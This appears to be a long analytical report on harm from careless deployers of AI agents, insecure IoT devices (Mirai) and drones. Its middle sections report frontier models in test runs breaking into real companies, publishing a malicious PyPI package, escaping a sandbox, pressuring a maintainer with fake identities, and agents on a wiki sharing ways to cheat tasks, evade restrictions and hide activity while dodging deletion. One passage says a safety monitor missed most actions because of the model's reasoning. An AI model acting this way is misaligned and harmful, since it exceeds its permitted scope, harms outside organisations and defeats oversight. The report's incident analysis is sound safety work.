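| Badly protected passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Runaway use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
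| Poor monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

Of these, 329 (63%) came from Reddit and 192 from GitHub. Akhond and colleagues didn't sort the weaknesses by who was responsible, so the study gives no percentage for deployers or for the software. The split between Reddit and GitHub can't be used instead. Reddit users mostly describe their own set-ups and GitHub issues mostly describe code, but the Reddit posts often blame the software. One describes an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and no record of what the agent had done. The deployer may have exposed the gateway, but OpenClaw ships with the sandbox off, and its programmers decided how to store passwords and what to log.

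The numbers aren't rates of harm. Akhond and colleagues treat the posts as reports of concerns, not as confirmed flaws, and some posts repeat news their writers had read elsewhere. The filter may also have missed many relevant posts. A check of 200 discarded posts found no relevant ones, but that result is consistent with up to 1.5% of discarded posts being relevant. With nearly 24,000 discarded, that could be about 350 posts, twice as many as the study kept.

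Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 pieces of security advice from the comments. The most common recommendations were giving the agent less access (27%) and isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%). They argue that users keep passing on this advice because the software lacks these protections, and that safeguards should be defaults, "not left to users".

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM, supports this with evidence from the code. In February OpenClaw had many protections, including device pairing for the control page, lists of permitted users and tools, and an automatic check of the settings. But a deployer could set permissions for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and the rules about which took priority were complicated, so people could easily weaken a protection by accident. The automatic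 check could miss the mistake because a setting can be valid without being what the deployer wanted.

### Malicious add-ons

A deployer who keeps the control page private and installs every update can still let an attacker in by downloading a malicious skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's add-on marketplace. In its early months, ClawHub didn't require submitted code to be reviewed, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. The number of malicious skills found later reached 1,184 as the investigation widened.

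Koi traced 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, so there were probably few attackers, unlike the many deployers who installed their skills. The skills were distributed through one marketplace, and reviewing them there could have protected everyone who downloaded from it.

Other skills were dangerous without being clearly malicious. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted more than 127 that asked for private keys or passwords, including, in some cases, the master password to a password manager. A beginner has no good way to judge whether such a request is reasonable. Another 179 skills downloaded unsigned, password-protected programs from GitHub.

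ClawHub's skills now go through automated scanners, but the scanners often disagree. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 submissions. More than 80% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and all three agreed on 0.69%. Using several scanners is sensible because they look for different things. VirusTotal searches for known kinds of malware, for example, while SkillSpector checks the meaning of the instructions for risks. But the marketplace has to decide what to do with skills that only one scanner flags. Blocking them all would probably remove many harmless skills, while blocking only those that all the scanners flag would let nearly everything through.

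Malicious skills have continued to appear despite screening. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new ones, including two that stole information from Mac computers. Nobody has published a consistent measure over time of the share of downloads that are malicious, so it isn't possible to say how much screening has helped.

### Many careless people or one copied mistake

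Even if OpenClaw is private by default, the way exposed installations cluster suggests that they don't each reflect one person's careless choice. About half of the 63,070 that CyberDesserts found were on the networks of three Chinese cloud companies: roughly 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard saw similar clustering and suspected that people were reusing insecure set-ups. BestHub mentions a wave of Chinese tutorials and one-click installation scripts. People who follow these tutorials may never learn that their installation is open to the internet.

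The clustering of exposed installations at cloud companies does not by itself show that deployers' mistakes had a common cause. Home routers hide most home computers from scanners, so the same pattern would appear even if every deployer had made the mistake independently. Censys warned that the large share it saw at Alibaba, at least 30% in January, might partly reflect what its scanners can see. Comparing deployers at the same cloud company who did and didn't use a ready-made script would help show whether the scripts contributed, but nobody has published such a comparison.

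The size of the user base also suggests that defaults matter. If there were 500,000 deployers, about 17% of them had an exposed installation at the April peak. If there were two million, about 4% did. Most people evidently kept the page private, many of them probably by leaving the setting alone. The exposed minority probably includes both people who opened the page knowingly and people who copied someone else's mistake. For the second group, correcting one popular script or container image would do more than thousands of individual warnings. The Mirai attacks had already exploited a similar repeated mistake, in which a manufacturer put the same bad password on many devices.

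### Whether the maintainers' changes reduced exposure

No measurement shows that any of the maintainers' changes reduced exposure. Device pairing, the settings check and VirusTotal scanning were all in place by February, but exposure kept rising until at least April. The changes may still have helped, because the number of users was also growing and exposure might have risen faster without them. Scanners also count a page as exposed even when pairing or tokens would stop an intruder from getting past it.

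The fall between April and July appears to be real, but it has several possible causes. Enthusiasm for OpenClaw had been fading since March, and Chinese authorities had begun restricting its use in state bodies. Some deployers may also have read the warnings and closed their pages to the internet. CyberDesserts points out that closing the page removes an installation from the count without changing what the agent is allowed to do, which add-ons it runs or how old its software is.

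The more ambitious changes came too late to affect the July figure. Version 2.0, with stronger sandboxing and approvals, appeared at the end of August. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an audit finished in September by the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high-severity and none critical. The maintainers fixed them in the main release and in a separate long-term support version. Such versions normally receive security fixes without frequent new features, which should suit people who can't keep up with a release every two days. Censys could test whether these changes work by reading the version on each exposed OpenClaw page, as it already does for n8n. If far fewer new installations than old ones were exposed, the new defaults would probably be part of the reason.

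## Accidents in which frontier developers were the deployers

Many OpenClaw installations are exposed because nobody checked one network setting. In 2026, some of the best-resourced organisations in AI made a similar mistake. They tested new models' hacking ability in environments that they wrongly believed had no internet connection, and the models broke into real companies' systems.

Developers run such tests before they release a model, to learn what an attacker could do with it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret text hidden on another machine. Testers usually turn off the filters that stop the public version from helping with attacks, because the filters would hide how capable the model is. Outsiders' safety then depends on the barrier around the test and on the model's own good behaviour.

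### Anthropic's four accidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four accidents that the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic was the deployer because it ran the tests, although an outside security firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Each time, Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

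The most serious damage came from an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it worked out that the company was real. The earliest accident, which Anthropic found last, happened in January, when a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

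On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own logs only because of this accident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic began the search two days after the disclosure, found three break-ins within a day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first hadn't noticed the break-ins.

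That search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some others, including the one from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting logs for an outside review by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million logs of tests, training and other internal work, and found no other cases as serious.

The missing precautions were fairly simple. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had carefully checked the connections beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened, and Anthropic's instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The company paused outside tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a human. Outside testers must now isolate their environments by default and verify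 the isolation before each test. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that the task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for unintended routes.

Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it mainly blamed the test set-up, and was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, a research model, had stopped by itself. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted the evidence to suit the task and pursued the task recklessly. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the log, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. When they did the same with the research model, it usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

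### One contractor, several developers

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark had exploited a security flaw at another company, which Meta didn't name, during a test. A spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement very brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

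Google's accidents happened earlier but became public later. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies during tests run by Irregular (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Here too, a fictional company had a real company's name. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real, and it reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google then contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

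Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the same security problems caused the accidents at several developers. This was a common-cause failure, since one contractor's environments led to at least eight accidents at three of the world's largest AI developers. The risk was therefore concentrated in a single contractor, whose repairs could protect all its customers. But Irregular wasn't solely to blame. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, so each side could assume that the other had dealt with the internet connection.

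Such accidents may be avoidable during testing. METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet to see what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have. But it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone.

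AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, in 10 of which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used, so the runs weren't independent, and these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave by itself.

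In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Like Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer faced a hostile agent that someone else had started. AISI found no resulting harm, but said it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the test systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for each decision to allow access and is adding live monitoring.

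### The German wiki

In May 2026, AI agents began filling DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, with messages to one another. Anyone can edit the site, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents made more than 15,000, in which they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Seetharaman and Satter revealed this on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, drawing on a report by independent researchers.

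The researchers had good circumstantial evidence that OpenAI was the deployer. About half the accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

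The obvious missing precaution was a barrier to stop agents under test from posting on public websites. The main victim was the wiki's moderator, who spent tens of hours, on evenings over six weeks, deleting pages one by one (Business Today, 2026). When the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backups with names beginning "ZZZ".

Volunteers have since searched for more cases, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a school chemistry class. Most of the finds are small, and the volunteers can't tell who was running the agents, so some could belong to small deployers. Incident records are inconsistent even for the well-documented case, since the OECD's monitor has two entries for it, one dated 2023 and the other 2024.

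### Carelessness in large and small organisations

These organisations made mistakes much like those of hobbyists. Someone who runs OpenClaw from a copied script assumes that whoever wrote it dealt with security, much as the developers relied on Irregular. Anthropic, like many hobbyists, also relied too much on a sentence in the prompt. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the model may discover that the second is false.

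Large companies also use personal-style agents. Bonifield (2026) reports that a Meta engineer asked an internal agent, which Meta described as similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent also posted a public reply unprompted, and its advice was wrong. As a result, Meta employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, although Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

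Expertise and money don't prevent carelessness. They may even encourage one kind of it, because people who have run thousands of uneventful tests have less reason to check the next one.

A developer's mistake can be more serious, partly because a developer runs so many agents. In the first three Anthropic accidents, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The rate was probably higher among the runs that actually had an open connection. At the overall rate, someone who did one such run a day would wait 64 years on average for an accident, while a developer can do that many runs in a short time. A developer counts as one actor in the sum of expected harm, but its yearly chance of an accident grows with every run.

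The developers' agents can also do more, and no known accident with a hobbyist's OpenClaw agent comes close to the scale of these accidents. Each of Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and the research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. At OpenAI, around 1,200 agents used a shared message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

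Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have stopped its first three accidents, so a small deployer renting a model would have found it hard to cause them. But the damage was limited to stolen login details, exposed or deleted data and many hours of cleaning up. These accidents support the view that developers can have larger accidents than small deployers, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

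### Whether developers can make up for their mistakes

Developers keep logs of what their agents did, have the resources to investigate, and can correct a model for everyone who uses it. Anthropic's response to the Mythos 5 accident is the best evidence for this. When Anthropic recreated the accident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In other simulated tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The newer models may have behaved better partly because they detected the simulation, but the improvement is still large.

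OpenAI made a similar correction when a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during internal use. The company suspended access, then wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

But a developer can also make a model worse for everyone. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one to accept failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. It now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. MJ Rathbun's deployer also chose convenience over caution by telling the agent to stop asking questions, but that choice affected only one agent.

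Logs, too, are useful only if somebody reads them. The preliminary version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not know this when it released the finished model in February. By the time Anthropic found the January log, Andrew Bird's agent, running on Opus 4.6, had reportedly removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. If Anthropic had read the log before the release, it would have had a much more serious example of the model taking risky actions without asking. It already knew that Opus 4.6 sometimes did this, so it might have released the model anyway.

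Automated reading doesn't fully solve the problem. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI accident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Other people can learn from an investigation only if the developer publishes it, and the developers differed greatly in how soon they said anything:

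| Accident | When it happened (2026) | When the deployer or developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Weeks before the news report | 4 September |

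Anthropic and AISI published detailed accounts within about a week of their first discoveries. Google waited about seven weeks and confirmed its accidents only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had felt that the accidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

OpenAI's silence about the wiki is harder to defend. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said that it had refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It argued that the industry had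 no standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish its own framework.

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within 15 days in most cases according to Nolan. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki episode but wouldn't say when. A confidential report may help a regulator, but it doesn't warn the moderators of other wikis. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose.

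Outside investigators also depend on the developer for access. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. According to Redwood Research, their review focused mostly on one week in July and left out earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

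Anthropic offered METR better terms, with an initial eight weeks, logs from outside the period of the accidents, and employees who were free to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. METR still had this access only because Anthropic chose to grant it.

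Small deployers are just as free to keep accidents quiet, but a large company has more trouble keeping secrets. OpenAI's employees talked to reporters, members of Congress knew whom to write to, and the law firm Steptoe notes that courts may be able to demand the messages agents leave behind. Developers' accidents may therefore come to light more often than hobbyists' do, though sometimes months late and through someone other than the developer.

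## Insecure home devices: the Mirai botnet and the ban on default passwords

Hobbyists' known accidents with AI agents have been fairly small, but neglect by owners of internet-connected devices has already helped cause large harm to strangers. In autumn 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, most of them on home internet connections. Attackers used them to knock major websites offline. Many owners' only mistake was leaving the factory password unchanged.

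### How Mirai spread

Mirai built a botnet, a network of infected devices under an attacker's control. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed its growth from seven months of internet traffic and from its victims' records. Each infected device contacted internet addresses at random, much as strangers now probe for OpenClaw installations left open to the internet. When another device answered, Mirai tried ten logins from a list of 62 usernames and passwords, many of them factory settings for particular products. If a login worked, a server installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching for others.

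Mirai began infecting devices on 1 August 2016. It had infected 11,000 within ten minutes and nearly 65,000 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices then settled at between 200,000 and 300,000, briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

The attackers used the botnet to flood websites with so much traffic that real visitors couldn't get through. On 21 September they hit journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security, with 623 gigabits per second, about 35 times the average for attacks on the site. A month later, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attacker was probably aiming at gaming services such as PlayStation's, and the other companies were affected because they also relied on Dyn.

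No single device could have done this. If 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part in the attack on Krebs's site, each sent about 2 to 3 megabits per second, less than streaming a high-definition film uses. The devices would have hurt nobody if an attacker had not combined them. AI agents are more dangerous in this respect, because an agent can harm a stranger without an attacker's help.

Many devices shared a factory password, so the owners' mistakes also had a common cause. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the botnet's make-up depended strongly on the market shares and design decisions of a few manufacturers.

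### Why owners had little reason to act

An infected camera kept showing a picture, so its owner had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. The harm fell on the websites under attack and the people trying to use them. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and people tend to take too little care when their carelessness mostly harms others. The victims were also often far from the infected devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had over 40% of the infections, while half of the targets were in the United States.

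In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (2021), Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues asked Dutch customers why they had acted on a warning about Mirai. Only 11 of the 50 who had received a warning gave a reason that concerned other people. Among those whose provider had cut off most of their internet access, the most common reason was wanting it back.

Even an owner who wanted to protect others would have found it hard to fix an infected device. Many of these devices have no screen or obvious settings page. The internet provider usually can't tell which device in the house is infected, so it can only send general advice, such as to restart everything and change the passwords.

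### The quarantine experiment

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an internet provider could get the owners of infected devices to act. Providers are a promising place to intervene because they know which customer is using an IP address. In the researchers' worldwide data, about 88% of the addresses with Mirai infections belonged to consumer broadband networks.

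The researchers worked with a European provider that had several million customers and received daily lists of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email or a control group.

The provider blocked the quarantined customers from all but 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and sites with clean-up tools. If they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice about the infection and steps for removing it. They could restore their connection immediately by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, although the provider withdrew this option after repeated quarantines. The second group received advice by email and kept their normal connection. The control group heard nothing for two weeks.

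An infected device can go undetected for days, so Çetin and colleagues counted a customer as clean at 14 days only if their monitoring systems found no sign of the infection for another 21 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

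Quarantine raised the share of customers whose devices were clean by about 18 percentage points, from 74% among those who were not notified to 92%. That is roughly seven of the 40 customers, but with groups this small, the true benefit could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. Quarantine also cut the median infection from almost three days to about one, which matters because an infected device can attack strangers until somebody cleans it.

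Email had no detectable effect, but the results are compatible with anything from a 15-point drop in the clean-up rate to a 21-point rise. Email looked slightly better in two other studies. Rodríguez and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2019, but a fault in the provider's mail server left only 16 people in the email group. Among the customers they later surveyed, 35 of the 39 in quarantine were clean, compared with 8 of the 11 who had received an email and 23 of the 45 in the control group. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) covers customers whose servers had settings that attackers could abuse. The problem was fixed by 87% of those quarantined, 76% of those emailed and over half of those who heard nothing. Quarantine did best in all three studies, and email may help somewhat.

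Many people recovered without help partly because Mirai lives in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removes it. But when Çetin and colleagues infected and restarted devices in a laboratory, most were reinfected within an hour, and the router in under two minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier stage of the study, only five had another infection in the following five months. The researchers have no satisfactory explanation for why so few were reinfected.

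Customers could solve the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider they had run a virus scanner, typically on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40% disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. Quarantine probably worked because it gave owners a reason to deal with the infection, so they kept trying until something helped.

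But of the 137 customers quarantined in the two stages of the study, 22 complained that they couldn't work and six threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider also has to pay for the system and the help desk, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, so the externality that explains the owners' neglect discourages providers from acting too. Çetin and colleagues note that only a fraction of providers quarantine customers, and suggest that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

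### Rules for manufacturers

Lawmakers in California, Britain and the European Union have instead put duties on the companies that make the devices. California's law, in effect since January 2020, requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, the manufacturer must either give each device its own password or make the owner choose a new one before first use. This protects strangers even if the owner never thinks about security.

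Britain's rules came into force on 29 April 2024 and apply to consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network. They ban default passwords that are universal or easy to guess. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report security flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. Importers and retailers have duties too, according to *Regulations*, guidance from the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the rules. A company that breaks them faces a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, and further daily fines if the breach continues. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *What is the PSTI Act and what are its implications?* nevertheless calls the requirements "relatively modest".

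The best evidence on passwords comes from just before the deadline. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 17 of 33 manufacturers already met the password rule for all their products. The true share may have been lower, because researchers had approached 394 companies and some declined for fear of the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 46% complied at least partly.

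Since the deadline, researchers have measured the duty to accept reports of flaws, which outsiders can check from a company's website. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) looked at 491 manufacturers worldwide and found that 41% offered security researchers a way to report a flaw, up from 36% in 2024 and 10% in 2018. Only 28% also gave the response times that the British rules require.

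The share that met both conditions more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, when the rules came into force. That is some evidence that the law worked, although reporting policies had already been spreading for years. The 28% covers popular brands worldwide, so it isn't Britain's compliance rate. Compliance looks much better in British shops. Panesar and colleagues checked popular manufacturers at three UK retailers, and all of them had a reporting policy. New companies do worse, since only 16 of the 68 manufacturers added to the list in 2025 had one.

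A reporting policy helps secure a camera only if somebody finds a flaw, the manufacturer fixes it and the fix reaches the device.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers more of this process. From September 2026, manufacturers must alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most of the other requirements, including secure default settings and security updates, apply from December 2027. Panesar and colleagues expect the Act to speed up the adoption of reporting policies, which would not reach every manufacturer until about 2040 at the 2025 pace.

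### What a password ban leaves untouched

A ban on default passwords doesn't change devices people already own, and a camera or router can stay in use for many years. According to ITPro, the security company Akamai reported in November 2023 that a Mirai botnet was still targeting routers and video recorders with default logins. California's law had taken effect almost four years earlier, but it covered only devices sold in California.

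Attackers can also get in without a password. In November 2016 a new version of Mirai exploited a flaw in home routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider. In the Dutch survey of 2019, 33 of the 95 customers thought that the infected device was a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. Many people used these to run Domoticz, free home-automation software with a flaw that let Mirai bypass the login, even if the password was strong and unique.

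Deutsche Telekom could repair its customers' routers quickly, with very little effort from the customers, because the routers accepted automatic updates. Antonakakis and colleagues recommend automatic updates for home devices generally, along with default settings that block access from outside the home. But updates can also spread malware. In 2025 attackers broke into a router manufacturer's update server and used it to expand a botnet called Aisuru, which later sent almost 30 terabits of traffic per second to one target, more than 40 times the traffic that hit Krebs's site.

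Nobody appears to have measured whether the password laws reduced infections. The total number of attacks wouldn't show whether they did, because attackers move on to other weaknesses and old devices stay online. A better test would compare infection rates for the same kinds of device sold in Britain shortly before and after April 2024. Internet providers could help, since they can match infections to customers, but they would first need a reliable way to tell which device in the house is infected.

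## Drones: registration, remote identification and built-in flight limits

A drone owner can hit somebody just by misjudging a flight, whereas the cameras and routers that Mirai infected harmed strangers only because an attacker took control of them. Drones also spread quickly. The technology writer Chris Anderson, quoted in *Grounding Innovation* (Ravich, 2018), observed that they went from hackers' devices to toys costing under $100 in less than four years. Hobbyists had flown model aircraft for decades, but that took practice. The new drones stabilize themselves in flight, so a buyer with no aviation training can fly one the same day.

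### Who flies drones and what goes wrong

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, counts people who fly drones for fun separately from those who fly them for work. By its figures, about 323,000 people held a valid recreational registration at the end of 2025 and flew an estimated 1.6 million drones. That estimate relies on a survey of owners, and the true number could be anywhere from 0.4 million to 1.9 million. Another 425,000 drones were on a separate register for businesses and public bodies, although about a quarter of the operators on it fly only for fun.

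The size of the commercial fleet depends on which drones are counted. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), repeats an earlier FAA forecast of more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025. The FAA has since decided to count only drones with a current registration. That change would more than double the calculated accident rate per drone, even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

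Pilots, police officers and others report drones that fly where they shouldn't. Airspace Watch (2025) cites an FAA count of 411 such incursions in the first quarter of 2025, or about 1,600 a year if the other quarters were similar. Hobbyists' survey answers suggest roughly 15 million recreational flights a year, which would mean about one reported incursion per 9,000 flights. Including commercial flights would make the rate even lower.

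But reports of sightings are a poor measure of danger, because some of the objects are probably balloons or birds, and pilots miss many real drones. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found that skilled pilots approaching a runway usually can't see a nearby drone, especially a hovering one, according to General Aviation News' *New study shows most drones flying in controlled airspace lack FAA approval* (2020). NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) contains more detailed accounts, but it is a selection of 50 cases, so it can't be used to calculate a rate either.

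Confirmed collisions with crewed aircraft are rare. In September 2017 a hobbyist near New York flew his drone two and a half miles away, well out of sight, and relied on its app to warn him of any restrictions. It hit an Army helicopter, which landed safely with a dented rotor blade. No small civilian drone is known to have brought down a crewed aircraft in the United States. Injuries on the ground are more common. Hospital records from the late 2010s suggest several hundred emergency visits a year, mostly for cuts from propellers. Bystanders sometimes get hurt too. At a Seattle parade in 2015, a two-pound drone hit a building, fell and knocked a woman unconscious.

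### Registration and the knowledge test

Since 21 December 2015, hobbyists have had to register with the FAA if they fly a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms). They must also mark the drone with their registration number. One registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones, while businesses must register each one. The number lets investigators trace a drone to its owner, and regulators hoped that people who knew this would fly more carefully.

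John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the rule in court. A 2012 law barred the FAA from making any new rule about model aircraft, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (May 2017) a federal appeals court agreed with him that registration was such a rule. Congress restored registration that December, and in 2018 it replaced the old exemption with the current conditions for recreational flying. Nobody appears to have studied whether hobbyists flew differently during the seven-month gap, which may have been too short to show much.

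In *Deadly Drones*, Calandrillo, Oh and Webb (2020) call registration unnecessary and ineffective. They argue that a drone's registration number may be unreadable after a crash, that people with bad intentions won't register, and that the FAA has no real way to enforce the requirement. They also object that strangers could look up owners' addresses, although GAO reported in 2024 that the FAA doesn't generally make owners' details public.

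Their point about bad intentions is correct but matters little for careless owners, who have no particular reason to hide. The weakness of registration for these owners is that it doesn't teach them to fly. Someone can enter an address, stick a number on a drone and still not know about an airport two miles away.

The knowledge test deals with this more directly. The law requires every recreational flyer to pass it and to show proof if an officer asks. The test is free and online, and anyone who chooses a wrong answer sees an explanation and tries again, so everyone who finishes passes. By the end of 2025, the FAA had counted 1.25 million certificates. They never expire, so the total includes people who gave up flying years ago and doesn't show what share of current flyers took the test. There also seems to be no study comparing the flights of people who took the test with those of people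 who didn't.

A short test before the first flight at least suits a hobby that people take up and drop quickly. In the first year of a long study, ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, found that owners often abandoned their drones after three or four months (*sUAS Traffic Analysis*). A safety campaign aimed at existing owners would miss many of the next year's beginners.

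### Remote ID and the police

People on the ground can't read the registration number on a drone 300 feet up, so the FAA introduced Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate". About once a second, the drone broadcasts its identifying number, position, altitude and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Drones with built-in Remote ID also broadcast the pilot's position, while add-on modules for older drones broadcast the take-off point instead. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal. Only the FAA can match the number to an owner, and it can share the owner's details with the police.

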